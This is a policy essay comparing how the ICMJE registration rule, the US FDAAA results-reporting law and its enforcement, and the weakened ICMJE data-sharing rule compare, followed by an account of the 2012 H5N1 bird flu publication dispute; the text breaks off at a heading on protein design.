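Blanco and colleagues want journals to print, at the end of the abstract and in the main text, the dates of registration and first enrolment, the registry's name, a link to the entry, and a plain statement of whether the trial was registered on time. They also want editors to check the registration themselves instead of leaving it to peer reviewers, and they want *The BMJ* to define its terms in the submission form.

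Opening the link would catch some basic errors. In May 2026 *EP Europace*, a heart-rhythm journal, published a study of the Watchman FLX heart implant under the registration number of a different trial. The publisher was investigating by September, according to Retraction Watch's *Journal investigating paper on heart device with registration number for wrong trial* (2026). The wrong number may be a slip, but nobody seems to have checked it against the registry before publication.

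Other proposals would have someone other than the journal impose the penalty. Loder (2017), in *The persistent problem of unregistered clinical trials*, compared late registration to the "never events" of hospital care, such as operating on the wrong part of the body, which American insurers may refuse to pay for. Funders could hold back part of a grant, and ethics boards their final approval, until the trial was registered. Editors could report offenders to their universities, which could consider late registration when deciding promotions. Funders and ethics boards have a big advantage over journals because they can act before the first patient enrols, while registering on time is still possible.

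Many editors would rather be lenient. The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals, has suggested judging each paper case by case because, it says, registration has little bearing on a study's quality or ethics. Loder replied that this leads researchers to believe nobody takes the rule seriously. The committee also overlooks any failed trials that the same team may have hidden.

Fairness is a better argument for leniency. An author defending a colleague in a developing country told *The BMJ* that the researcher had done the study alongside a very busy job, whereas drug companies have departments for compliance. The data on who registers late support this argument. A strict rule hurts small teams without funding most, and many of them seem never to have heard of it. But registration costs little, and an ethics board could tell every team about the rule in time to register.

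Some publishers have compromised. Dove Medical Press' *Clinical trials* allows the publisher's journals to consider a trial registered late if the investigators registered it before they analysed the data, so that all results affecting human health can be published. This would admit investigators who honestly forgot to register. But in many trials the investigators know which patients are on the treatment and can see how they are doing long before any formal analysis, and an outsider has no good way to check when the analysis began.

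Editors could also publish late-registered trials with a prominent label, as Haslberger and colleagues suggest. One sentence would be enough to warn readers to be careful. But a label is a mild penalty for a company or researcher who wants to see how a trial turns out before registering it.

Most of the trials that *The BMJ* refused were still published, but only because other journals were willing to print them. If every journal were as strict, good research could go unpublished unless investigators had another outlet. Loder suggested posting the results on ClinicalTrials.gov or a sponsor's website. Companies often do this already, but universities and hospitals seldom do.

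## The US law of 2007: the same duty with fines behind it

The editors made registration a condition of publication but never required anyone to post results. In September 2007, Congress required both for many trials of medical products in section 801 of the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act. The act also let the FDA fine those who failed to comply.

In July 2007 the campaign group Public Citizen published *A Policy Study of Clinical Trial Registries and Results Databases*, by Damle, Lurie and Wolfe. The study reports that researchers had recently pooled trial results posted in GlaxoSmithKline's online database and found that the company's diabetes drug Avandia raised the risk of a heart attack. GlaxoSmithKline had agreed to keep a results register when it settled the New York lawsuit over paroxetine. None of the four public registries the study examined held any results. Seventeen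 private databases did, but only six gave tables detailed enough for a reader to work out how much a treatment changed patients' risk.

### What the Act requires

The Act applies to trials in which investigators assign participants an FDA-regulated drug, medical device or biological product such as a vaccine. The trial must also have a connection to the United States, such as an American hospital that enrols patients. Phase 1 drug trials and small feasibility studies of devices are exempt.

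One responsible party, usually the sponsor, must register the trial within 21 days of the first enrolment. It must post summary results within a year of the "primary completion date", when investigators last examine a participant for the primary outcome. According to *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* (Califf, Cutler and colleagues, 2025), a company seeking approval for a product can postpone posting its results, and anyone with a good reason can ask for an extension.

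| | Editors' rule | US law |
|---|---|---|
| Trials covered | Any study that assigns people to a health-related intervention | Trials of FDA-regulated products with a US connection, except the earliest ones |
| Registration deadline | Before the first patient joins | 21 days after the first patient joins |
| Results | Not required | Within a year of primary completion |
| Who must comply | Investigators who want to publish in a member journal | The sponsor, whether or not it wants a paper |
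| Penalty | Refusal of the paper | Fines, action against grants, injunction or prosecution |

The law is much narrower than the editors' rule. It doesn't cover a trial of psychotherapy, exercise or a surgical technique unless the trial also tests a product the FDA regulates. Robert Califf, the FDA's commissioner until January 2025, and his colleagues give a preliminary internal estimate that the law covers under 15 percent of the registered studies that began between January 2017 and January 2023. But many of the others are observational studies, which the editors also exempt.

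But the law also covers trials whose sponsors don't want to publish a paper, so the editors have no leverage over them. A company that abandons a failed drug must still register the trial and may have to post the results.

For almost ten years, sponsors and researchers disagreed about which trials the Act covered. The US health department settled most of these disagreements with a regulation that took effect on 18 January 2017. It defined the covered trials by criteria that outsiders can mostly check against the registry's fields, and specified who could delay reporting results. It also extended the reporting duty to trials of products that the FDA had not approved.

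A federal court ruled in February 2020 that the reporting duty also covered trials from 2007 to 2017, according to *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov*. Sponsors still need not post results if the trial ended before the regulation took effect and the product has never been approved (FDA (2024)), so companies can legally withhold trial results for many drugs that failed before 2017.

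### How many sponsors posted results

The first results under the new regulation were due in January 2018. *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) examined the whole registry and identified 4,209 trials whose results were due by September 2019. Sponsors had submitted results on time for 1,722 trials (41 percent), late for 964, and not at all for 1,523. The share submitted on time had not risen since July 2018.

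Earlier studies reported lower figures, such as 22 percent in 2012, but they included trials that the law did not cover. The median trial in DeVito's sample took 424 days to report, 59 days over the limit, so some sponsors missed the deadline narrowly.

In the most recent official figure, announced by the FDA in April 2026, 29.6 percent of the trials that were past their deadline and very likely covered by the law had no results in the registry. The comparable figure in DeVito's sample was 36 percent. Sponsors' habits may have improved less than the figures suggest, because the two counts used different methods and many sponsors in the later one had years longer to catch up.

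The FDA did not say how many sponsors had reported on time. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, found that the average time to posting results exceeded a year for studies linked to drugs approved between 2016 and 2024. Some sponsors could legally postpone their results and others may have had no duty to post them, so this average doesn't prove sponsors broke the law.

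Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, accused companies of suppressing unfavourable results. In their commentary *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't*, the lawyers Wicks and Clissold (2026) blame staff turnover, missed deadlines and confusion about who is responsible. Lawyers in this field have clients to defend, but DeVito's data mostly support them. Trials run by the US government had the worst record, with 31 percent reported on time, and government agencies have no share price to give them a reason to hide bad results. After adjustment for other differences, the odds of reporting on time were about 12 times as high for sponsors with the most registered trials as for the smallest sponsors.

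One finding does fit Makary's accusation. Companies were more likely than other sponsors to report on time, but their overdue trials were more likely to stay unreported. Some of those companies may have been hiding a bad result, and others may have gone out of business.

### Notices without fines

The FDA first sends the sponsor a private warning, called a pre-notice, which gives it 30 days to correct the problem. If the sponsor doesn't, the agency can issue a public notice of noncompliance, which gives it another 30 days. After that, the FDA can seek a fine of up to $10,000 for all the violations in a case, plus up to $10,000 for each further day, according to Clinical Research News' *FDA Releases Civil Money Penalties Procedures For Not Posting Clinical Trials, Results* (2020). A sponsor that held out for a year could owe about $3.7 million, more than GlaxoSmithKline paid to settle the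 New York lawsuit. A fine that size would be trivial for a company with a successful drug but could ruin a small research group.

The FDA has rarely gone beyond the first step. It sent 58 pre-notices between 2013 and April 2021, according to RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. Wicks and Clissold put the total at 232 by April 2026, so the rate rose from about seven a year to about 35. Even so, when the FDA sent informal reminders in March 2026, more than 3,000 trials appeared to be missing results or had not passed the registry's quality check.

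The first public notice went to the biotechnology company Acceleron Pharma in April 2021, more than 13 years after Congress passed the law. By July 2026 the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page on notices and penalties listed eight notices, to five companies, two individual doctors and a foundation. In October the agency sent noncompliance letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*), which apparently brings the total to ten. In July the page listed no fines, almost 19 years after the law passed, and there is no sign that the FDA has imposed any since.

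In 2023 the campaign group Universities Allied for Essential Medicines asked the FDA to send at least 250 pre-notices a year and to fine sponsors who ignored them. The FDA refused both requests in February 2024. It has to prove each violation, and a sponsor can demand a hearing before an administrative judge and then appeal, eventually to a federal court. FDA staff must also read confidential documents to confirm that the law covers a trial, and they have other inspection work that may matter more to patients.

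The FDA also argued that its letters work. All five sponsors that had received a public notice by December 2023 had resolved the problem. This is a reasonable argument for warning sponsors before fining them, but not for sending so few warnings. If a letter usually produces the missing results, sending a few hundred more each year would be a cheap way to get them. The agency did agree to publish its pre-notices, so receiving one is now somewhat embarrassing.

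### Ethics codes, funders and ethics committees

Other bodies adopted the duty to register at about the same time. Since 2008, the World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki, the best-known code of ethics for medical research, has required investigators to register every trial publicly before recruiting the first participant. The association can't punish anyone who ignores this requirement, but ethics committees around the world refer to the declaration when they review research.

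Funders have more power because they can withhold money. Since 2017 the US National Institutes of Health has required researchers to register the trials it funds and report their results, including trials the Act does not cover.

In Britain, the Health Research Authority made registration a condition of ethics approval in September 2013, much as the American Medical Association had recommended in 2004. A British team that doesn't register breaches the terms of its approval, even if it never submits a paper.

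These duties did not quickly change what universities did. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* covers 1,091 trials that reached primary completion between 2014 and 2017, mostly before the regulation and the funder's policy took effect. Investigators had registered 64 percent of them prospectively. They had posted results in the registry for 46 percent and published journal articles on 69 percent.

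Many universities had no internal rules either. A 2018 survey, revisited in *Evaluating the current landscape of clinical trials registration and results reporting policies*, found that 43 percent of American academic organisations had a policy on registering trials and 35 percent had one on reporting results. Some have since become stricter. The University of California, San Francisco, revised its policy in January 2026 to include "defined consequences for noncompliance", and its *Major Revisions to the Clinical Trials Registration and Reporting Policy* cites stricter enforcement of federal requirements as one reason. The FDA had still not fined anyone, so the possibility of a fine seems to have some effect by itself.

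### How much the law explains

ClinicalTrials.gov roughly tripled in size between May 2005 and the spring of 2007, before Congress passed the Act. This suggests that the law was not the only reason the editors' rule succeeded in getting trials registered. The editors also influenced the law's contents. Damle and colleagues found that both the House and the Senate bills required the World Health Organization's list of items, which the editors had been using since 2005.

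After 2007 the effects of the editors' rule and the law are much harder to separate, because a company testing a new drug now had to register the trial both to publish in the journals and to meet the FDA's requirements. Where only the editors' rule applies, registration can still be very poor, as it was in the trials of exercise after knee replacement. That suggests the law did a good deal to keep companies' registration rates high. But such trials also seldom go to member journals, so they are weak evidence of what the editors can do when authors badly want to publish with them.

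Compliance rates don't show that the editors achieved more than the law, which the FDA hardly enforced. Of the registered trials in member journals, 61 percent had registered prospectively, while only 41 percent of the trials in DeVito's sample had reported results on time. But posting results takes far more work than registering a trial, and the 61 percent leaves out every trial that never became a paper.

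Two lawyers at Hogan Lovells, interviewed in *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results* (Al-Faruque, 2026), offer better support. They said that manufacturers and researchers think more about publishing in a journal than about the separate duty to post results, and often don't know that the duty exists. In California, articles also outnumbered posted results, which is consistent with the lawyers' account.

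However, the law clearly got sponsors to post more results, which the editors had not attempted. *Methodology of clinical trials on sodium-glucose cotransporter 2 inhibitors registered on ClinicalTrials.gov* covers one class of diabetes drugs. Sponsors had posted results for 110 of the 124 completed trials that the law covered (89 percent), but for only 177 of the other 687 (26 percent). Companies post results more often than other sponsors, and they may have run more of the covered trials. But only 46 percent of industry-funded trials had results, so funding can't explain the whole difference.

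In October 2020, 30 British universities had 1,468 trials on ClinicalTrials.gov whose results were overdue by the World Health Organization's standard. These were about 90 percent of their trials with results due. The American law covered only four of the 1,468. Some of the universities may have published their results elsewhere, but without a legal duty they had seldom posted results in this registry.

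So the law changed behaviour even though the FDA never fined anyone. The most likely reason is that large companies employ people to make sure they meet their legal duties, and those people don't wait for a fine. This would also explain why a similar law in Europe has had uneven results. The European Union's 2014 regulation requires sponsors to post results within a year and allows fines. Yet Prescrire's *Will clinical trial registries finally contain all results?* (2026) reports that, for French trials completed in 2021, private sponsors had posted results within three years for 69 percent of their trials, and public sponsors for 21 percent of theirs.

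## The same editors' data sharing rule, proposed in 2016 and weakened in 2017

In January 2016 the ICMJE proposed a condition for publishing trials that was much more demanding than registration: authors would have to share the individual patient data behind their results within six months of publication. The rule it adopted in June 2017 only required authors to say whether they intended to share the data, and they could say no. Both the 2005 rule and this one came from the same committee, applied to the same kind of research and relied on the threat of refusing publication, so comparing them gives some idea of how much that threat can achieve.

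### The proposal

A paper on a trial mostly reports averages and totals. Individual patient data are the records behind them, with a row for each participant showing, for example, age, treatment and test results. Other researchers can use these records to rerun the analysis, ask new questions or combine data from several trials. In *Sharing Clinical Trial Data*, Taichman, Backus and colleagues (2016) argued that investigators have an ethical duty to share individual patient data because participants put themselves at risk. Investigators would first have to deidentify the data by removing names and other details that could reveal who a participant is.

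The proposal was moderate in some ways. Authors would have to share only the data needed to reproduce the article's findings, and could require applicants to get approval first. The requirement would cover only trials that began enrolling at least a year after the committee adopted it. Authors would describe their sharing plan when they registered the trial, and could later make access easier than planned but not harder.

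It would still have been a big change for most leading journals. *Sharing all types of clinical data and harmonizing journal standards* compared the policies of the ten general medical journals with the highest impact factors. Six of them, including the *New England Journal of Medicine*, *The Lancet* and *JAMA*, did not mention data sharing. *PLOS Medicine* required authors to make all the data behind their findings available, and *The BMJ* required trial authors to share data on request.

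If authors broke their promise to share data, editors could ask for an explanation, publish a warning to readers, inform the funder or university, or in some cases retract the paper. The timing weakened these penalties. Investigators must register a trial before a journal will consider it, but under this proposal they could wait until six months after publication to share their data. By then they would already have their publication, and an editor would be reluctant to retract a paper whose findings might be sound.

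### 319 comments

For the first time, the committee invited public comments on a draft policy. TCTMD's *ICMJE Gets an Earful on Its Data-Sharing Proposal for Clinical Trials* reports that the committee received 319. Most supported the proposal with reservations, and the six-month deadline was among the most disputed points. One commenter threatened never to publish in the committee's journals if the policy took effect.

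The researchers who run trials made the most organised objection. In *Toward Fairness in Data Sharing* (August 2016), Devereaux, Guyatt and colleagues opposed the proposal as it stood, and 282 investigators in 33 countries endorsed their paper. A large trial can take a decade, and the people who recruit its patients do so partly for the chance to lead later papers using the same data. If outsiders got the data after six months, they could write those papers first. Devereaux's group predicted that fewer doctors would join trials and that some teams would delay their main paper until they had prepared the later ones.

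They proposed that investigators keep exclusive use of the data for two years after the main paper, plus six months for each year the trial had taken, with a maximum of five years. A team that spent four years on a trial would have exclusive use for four years. They also wanted outsiders to help pay for the trial and for preparing the data. To reassure readers sooner, an independent statistician could check the results before publication.

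Some of the opposition to data sharing was self-interested, but the incentive problem was real. Registering a trial takes away nothing that an honest researcher needs, whereas investigators who share data may lose papers that would have advanced their careers, mostly for other people's benefit.

The day after the proposal appeared, the *New England Journal* published an editorial by Dan Longo and Jeffrey Drazen. As quoted on the blog Language Log, it described some researchers' worry that "research parasites" would take over the system. The editorial offended many scientists who reanalyse other people's data. Drazen had signed the proposal himself, and four days after the editorial he clarified that his journal was committed to sharing and would require it "when appropriate systems are in place". The FGED Society, which promoted the sharing of genomic data, posted its reply online after the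 journal declined to print it.

Sponsors were more accommodating than they had been about registration, perhaps because many companies already had systems for handling data requests. BIO, the biotechnology industry's trade association, generally supported the plan in its *Comments on Sharing Clinical Trial Data* (2016), but wanted it to apply only six months after regulators had approved a drug. It argued that earlier disclosure would expose commercial secrets and might make sponsors less willing to publish before approval. BIO also pointed out that authors often don't control the data, because the sponsor holds them. EFSPI (2016), the European federation of drug industry statisticians, argued that only approved researchers should have access, because nobody could make patient data impossible to trace. It also wanted those researchers to register their studies and publish the results, so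 that they couldn't run many analyses and report only the interesting ones.

Few patients commented on the proposal. One anonymous trial participant was "terrified" by it, having agreed to help a sponsor test a drug but not to share their data with the public. A later survey suggests this was a minority view. Mello, Lieou and Goodman (2018), in *Clinical Trial Participants' Views of the Risks and Benefits of Data Sharing*, surveyed 771 current and recent participants at three American medical centres. Most were willing to share their data for a wide range of uses if it was kept secure, although 22 percent were concerned about discrimination and 20 percent about companies exploiting the data for profit. The survey could not reach people who had stayed out of trials because of such worries.

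Supporters of open data thought the proposal was too weak. The Yale Open Data Access Project, which gives researchers access to company trials, suggested banning all of a trial's authors from member journals for three years if they failed to share their data on time. Senator Elizabeth Warren argued for data sharing in the *New England Journal*, in the same issue as the trialists' objection, as Outsourcing-Pharma's *US Senator calls for clinical trial data sharing, consortium responds* (2016) reported.

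### A statement instead of data

The committee announced its final rule in June 2017. Taichman, Sahni and colleagues (2017), in *Data Sharing Statements for Clinical Trials*, said the challenges were substantial and "the requisite mechanisms are not in place" to make everyone share their data. The final rule instead requires any trial paper submitted to a member journal on or after 1 July 2018 to state whether the authors will share individual participants' data, and if so which data, when, with whom and how. Trials that start enrolling on or after 1 January 2019 must also include a sharing plan in their registration.

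The editors printed four examples of acceptable statements. In the first, anyone can have all the data immediately, for any purpose. In the fourth, the answer to whether data will be available is "No", and the other answers are "Not available" or "Not applicable". They warned that they might consider an author's answer when deciding whether to publish, but set no standard for doing so.

The rule has barely changed since. ICMJE now says that "undecided" is not an acceptable answer, but some authors publishing outside its member journals still give a similar one. *Intravitreal aflibercept 8 mg in patients with neovascular age-related macular degeneration*, a 2026 paper on an eye drug sold by Bayer, says the availability of its data "will be determined later". It also says qualified researchers will get access once American and European regulators have approved the drug for that use.

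### What authors promised and what they shared

Most authors of trial papers in the top journals say they will share their data. Danchev, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Data Sharing*, examined 487 papers on trials published in *JAMA*, *The Lancet* and the *New England Journal* between July 2018 and April 2020. In 334 of them (69 percent), the authors said data would be available. The rate was highest for trials funded by the US National Institutes of Health, at 89 percent, and lowest for industry trials, at 61 percent. Of the 153 papers whose authors declined to share, 83 gave no reason.

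Danchev's team found only two data sets that anyone could download from a journal's website, and both came from the same trial. Nearly all the other authors had promised access on request, but the team did not send any requests, so it could not tell how much of that data was available. Its check of repositories, which store data for other researchers, is more informative. In 89 papers, the authors had promised to put their data in a repository, but the team found the data for only 17. Of the other 72 papers, 37 had made access conditional on a waiting period or on approval of the product, so some of those data may have appeared later, but 35 had set neither condition.

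In *Data sharing and reanalysis of randomized controlled trials in leading biomedical journals*, Naudet, Sakarovitch and colleagues (2018) tested whether authors keep a promise to share data on request. They asked for the data from 37 trials in *The BMJ* and *PLOS Medicine*, both of which already required sharing. The team followed each paper's instructions and sent up to three reminders. They obtained usable data for 17 trials, or 46 percent, well below the 80 percent they had set in advance as a sign that the policies worked.

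For nine of the others, the authors never replied or stopped replying after agreeing to share. For another six, the authors refused, though none of them mentioned patients' privacy. One group wanted £607 to prepare the data from two trials, which the team declined to pay because other groups had shared for free. Discussions over another trial were unresolved after seven months. For the remaining two, the authors sent data without enough information, such as clear labels, to rerun the analysis. When authors did share usable data, the team fully reproduced the primary outcomes in 14 of the 17 trials.

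A rate of 46 percent is disappointing for a compulsory policy, but it is high for medicine. Hamilton, Hong and colleagues (2023) combined 105 earlier studies in *Prevalence and predictors of data and code sharing* and found that private requests to authors for data succeeded 0 to 37 percent of the time. Compliance with compulsory policies ranged from 0 to 100 percent, depending on the journal and the type of data, so a strict rule can work in some fields. But authors who didn't want to share data could avoid *The BMJ* and *PLOS Medicine*, so those journals' policies probably looked somewhat more effective than they were.

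The weaker ICMJE rule seems to have done little to improve access to trial data in specialist journals. *Data Sharing and Reanalyses Among Randomized Clinical Trials Published in Surgical Journals* compared 65 trials published before the rule with 65 published after it. The number with a sharing statement rose from none to 11, but researchers could obtain data for only two trials in each group. Five of the 11 statements promised data on request, but none of those authors answered requests.

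Member journals do at least enforce the requirement to include a data sharing statement. Naudet, Siebert and colleagues report in *Medical journal requirements for clinical trial data sharing* (2021) that 98 of 100 randomly chosen trial papers from member journals in 2019 included a statement, compared with 25 of 100 from non-member journals that follow the editors' recommendations and had a data sharing policy. In trial registrations, authors often filled in the new data sharing field without agreeing to share. Among registered trials whose non-commercial funders had a data sharing policy, 77 percent included a plan, but only 12 percent expressed an intention to share.

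More recent sources describe much the same situation. *Journal data-sharing policies and its impact in publications*, a 2025 plan for a study of 303 journals, notes that more than 5,000 journals now follow the statement rule. But it says data availability is suboptimal because sharing takes a lot of effort and brings little academic reward. The 2025 edition of the CONSORT reporting guideline added an item on where readers can get a trial's data, but its explanatory paper acknowledges that data from most randomised trials are not shared.

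Demand for the data is also lower than supporters expected. *Supporting reanalysis and reuse of clinical trial data* (2026) reports that researchers never request or reuse many of the available data sets. This weakens the case for making every investigator prepare data, though a few reanalyses can matter a great deal, as the reanalysis of the paroxetine trial did.

### Why one demand succeeded and the other did not

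The two demands differed in almost every way that might affect compliance:

| | Registration, from 2005 | Data sharing, as proposed in 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to authors | Filling in a form | Preparing the data, and perhaps losing later papers to rivals |
| Checking | Look up a date in a public registry | Obtain the data and try to use them |
| Deadline | Before the trial starts | Six months after publication |
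| Place to deposit | One free registry, open to everyone | Several repositories, many tied to particular companies or funders |
| Researchers' views | Long-standing support, with objections mainly from industry | Organised opposition from trialists |
| Public pressure | A drug scandal, a lawsuit and a congressional hearing | Some political support, but no comparable scandal |

The editors explained the weakening mainly by a lack of mechanisms for sharing data, and they were partly right. In June 2016, Bierer, Li and colleagues were still only proposing a shared repository for trials from all sponsors, in *A Global, Neutral Platform for Sharing Trial Data*. But that platform, Vivli, opened in 2018, and the editors still ask only for a data sharing statement, so the lack of a repository was probably not the only obstacle. Money to prepare the data and credit for sharing them are still scarce,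 and the editors had listed both as unresolved problems.

Who opposed each rule probably mattered too. In 2004 the registration rule mainly threatened companies that wanted to hide failed trials, which is hard to defend in public. In 2016 the opponents were academics who ran large trials, and the editors wanted to publish their best papers. These academics had a respectable argument about fairness. The public consultation also gave them time to organise, whereas the editors had announced the registration rule without consulting on a draft.

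Under both rules, authors did best at whatever an editor could see in the manuscript. Nearly all the trial papers that member journals published in 2018 gave a valid registration number, but many of the trials had been registered late. Authors likewise supplied nearly all the required sharing statements, but often not the data. It may be roughly true that journals can make authors do easy things but not burdensome ones. But registering on time takes no more work than registering late, which suggests that ease of checking matters too.

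Two cases can't show how much each of these causes contributed, because nearly all of them favoured registration. The editors might have kept the stronger data sharing rule, despite the burden it imposed, if they had proposed it during a scandal or if trialists had supported it. Registration might have failed in 2005 without the paroxetine affair or a working registry. The comparison does show that the committee's support and its control over access to its journals were not enough on their own to secure a strong rule.

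Experiments within journals could separate some of the causes. Naudet, Siebert and colleagues want individual journals to try different rewards and penalties and measure the results. For example, a journal could ask for the data before publication instead of six months afterwards. Preparing the data would take just as much work, but the editor could still refuse the paper.

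## Two attempts to publish a paper and withhold part of it: bird flu in 2012 and protein design in 2025

The registration and data sharing rules both pushed authors to reveal more than they otherwise would. Journals have much less experience asking authors to withhold information, as withholding a dangerous AI model would require. At least twice, though, leading journals have tried to publish biology research while limiting its riskiest details to approved readers. The 2012 attempt, over bird flu, failed, and the journals printed the papers with their methods. The 2025 attempt, over AI protein design, has lasted so far, though there is little public evidence of how well it works.

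### What the editors promised in 2003

After the attacks of September 2001 and the anthrax letters that followed, politicians and scientists began to ask whether research journals might be helping terrorists. Microbiology journals had faced the problem earlier than most, and the American Society for Microbiology pressed the US National Academy of Sciences to hold a meeting about it, which led to an open workshop in Washington on 9 January 2003. The next day a smaller group of editors, scientists and officials met separately to discuss what journals should do.

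The result was the *Statement on Scientific Publication and Security* (2003), signed by 32 people who called themselves the Journal Editors and Authors Group. They included the editors of *Science*, *Nature* and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, and senior editors from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA*. Nearly all of them agreed that some information was too useful to terrorists to publish. Under the statement, if an editor concluded that a paper's potential harm outweighed its benefits, the authors should modify the paper or the journal should not publish it.

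The group announced the statement in February at a scientific conference in Denver. Hagmann reported in the *Bulletin of the World Health Organization* that some observers saw it as a move to avert heavy-handed government regulation.

The signatories left almost everything else to each journal. They admitted that they could not capture the dangerous information with "lists or definitions", so each editor would decide which papers needed a security review, who should carry it out and how to weigh the risks. Journals without a review procedure promised to create one in a "timely" way and tell their readers about it. The group set no deadline or penalty, and created no body for unsure editors to consult.

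The 2003 statement is a much weaker agreement than the registration rule of the following year. An editor can apply the registration rule by looking up a date, but two conscientious editors could read the same paper and reach opposite conclusions without either breaking the 2003 statement. Such disagreement matters more for dangerous information than for trials. Once any journal prints a dangerous method, everyone has it, so an earlier refusal by another editor has only delayed its release. The registration rule is only slightly weakened when another journal prints an unregistered trial that *The BMJ* has refused.

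The statement's signatories also promised to publish papers in enough detail for other scientists to reproduce the work, but removing dangerous details might make that impossible. They did not resolve this conflict or address whether a scientist with a good reason could see what an editor had removed. They recognised that researchers also spread results through seminars, meetings and the internet, where editors can encourage restraint but cannot require it.

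### The bird flu papers

H5N1 bird flu rarely infects people and hardly ever spreads between them, but about 59 percent of the people known to have caught it by 2012 had died. Until 2011, scientists did not know whether the virus could evolve to spread among mammals. Two teams funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) found that it could. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands submitted a paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison submitted one to *Nature*. Both papers described altered viruses that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers often use in place of humans.

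The journals' peer reviewers and the US government both recognised the danger before publication, and the government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) to examine both manuscripts. The board is a committee of outside experts that advises the government but can't give orders to journals. On 20 December 2011 the NIH announced the board's advice (reproduced with other official statements in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza*, 2013). The board wanted the papers to report their general conclusions but omit the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. It also wanted the authors to explain the benefits of the research and the safety measures in their laboratories. The US health department agreed and passed the advice to the authors and editors as a non-binding request.

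The board's members unanimously made the recommendation, which they called unprecedented in the life sciences. They argued that governments needed to know that bird flu could adapt to mammals so they could prepare for a natural pandemic, but that most readers did not need the method for making it adapt.

Neither journal rejected the request outright, but both wanted flu researchers to be able to get the missing details. Bruce Alberts, the editor of *Science*, said his journal's response would depend heavily on whether the government wrote a transparent plan for giving the details to responsible scientists who asked. The NIH announced that the government was working on secure access for people with "a legitimate need", but no such system existed yet when the editors were asked to remove the details.

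Other countries had a strong interest in the outcome. In May 2011, after years of negotiation, the members of the World Health Organization (WHO) had adopted an agreement under which countries share samples of potentially pandemic flu viruses and receive some of the resulting benefits. Fouchier and Kawaoka had obtained their original viruses through the WHO's network. On 30 December the WHO warned that the new research must not undermine the agreement. A country where bird flu was circulating could reasonably ask why it should send samples to foreign laboratories if it might not be allowed to read their findings.

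On 20 January 2012 the two teams and other flu researchers announced that they would stop experiments of this kind for 60 days to allow time for discussion. The journals had still not published either paper.

### Why the channel never opened

To share the details selectively, someone would have had to store them, decide which scientists in which countries qualified, and take responsibility if an approved reader leaked them. Withheld details could also have been legally harder to send to a foreign laboratory than published ones, because governments often restrict the transfer of sensitive technical information abroad but generally exempt published research.

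In February the WHO convened flu experts and other interested parties in Geneva. They concluded that nobody could create a suitable system quickly enough for these two papers, and favoured publishing them in full. Anthony Fauci, who ran the NIH's infectious disease institute and represented the United States, told *The New York Times* that this was "not unanimous, but a very strong consensus", as quoted by the blog emptywheel. The United States was among those who disagreed.

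At the meeting, Fouchier also explained that ferrets previously exposed to seasonal flu did not become severely ill from his altered virus, according to the medical news service MDedge. He inferred that most people would have some protection too. Fauci thought the new data justified another review and asked the board to reconvene, though the NIH still supported removing the details from the original versions.

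Both teams revised their manuscripts. The board met in closed session on 29 and 30 March, questioned the authors, heard from flu experts and journal editors, and received a classified briefing from security officials. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records that its members unanimously supported publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full. They voted 12 to 6 in favour of publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after his team had made some scientific clarifications.

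| Point in dispute | The majority | The minority |
|---|---|---|
| Could someone soon misuse Fouchier's paper? | Probably not, because the altered viruses did not seem to be both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air | Yes, because the altered viruses seemed able to spread and as dangerous as the natural strain |
| Would the details help to track bird flu? | They might help laboratories to recognise risky strains and governments to choose vaccines | Wild viruses might evolve differently, and looking for these mutations could distract from more important ones |
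| What would withholding do to international cooperation? | It could damage the free exchange of information on which flu preparedness depends | Cooperation was essential, but publication was unlikely to bring its full benefits soon |

All 18 voting members had access to the same manuscript and briefing, but they disagreed about what the viruses could do. A journal editor deciding alone, without classified information, would be less able to judge.

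The minority made the good point that existing surveillance could not detect a highly transmissible virus before it had spread, so knowing which mutations to look for might not help much. The majority relied partly on new evidence about how bird flu was evolving in the wild. CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*, from a news service at the University of Minnesota, points out that the board did not say what this evidence was. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether it justified the reversal.

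The majority still supported withholding in principle. They said Fouchier's paper should not include any further information that would enable someone to make a virus both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air. They and the minority agreed that scientists urgently needed a secure way to share sensitive findings with people who had a legitimate need for them. The NIH had said more than three months earlier that the government was working on one, but it still did not exist.

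Philip Campbell, the editor of *Nature* and a signatory of the 2003 statement, now said the journal was "delighted" and would publish as soon as any legal issues were settled, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*. NSABB's *U.S. Government Policies, Materials and Activities* records that the US health secretary had accepted the board's advice by 20 April. The Dutch government made Fouchier obtain an export licence before sending his revised paper to *Science*. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

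The papers came out partly because the revised manuscripts looked less dangerous than the originals, and in the end no board member objected to publishing Kawaoka's. But because nobody had built the channel, the board had to choose between giving the details to everyone and giving them to almost nobody. Some of the 12 might have preferred an option in between.

The editors held back the two papers for about half a year at the request of a board that had no power over them, even though the papers were bound to attract enormous attention. This is some evidence that leading journals will cooperate in withholding research, at least when a government asks and the danger is easy to understand.

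But a journal becomes involved late in the process. The virus already existed when Fouchier submitted his paper, and he outlined the work at a conference in Malta before the board reviewed it. The board thought that institutions should identify this kind of risk early in a project. On 29 March the US government issued a policy requiring reviews for such risks in research it funded. The Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks* (2013) set out tougher options for Congress, including compulsory federal review before publication and licences for the researchers involved, but warned that these might reduce the number and quality of studies.

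### Protein design and DNA orders

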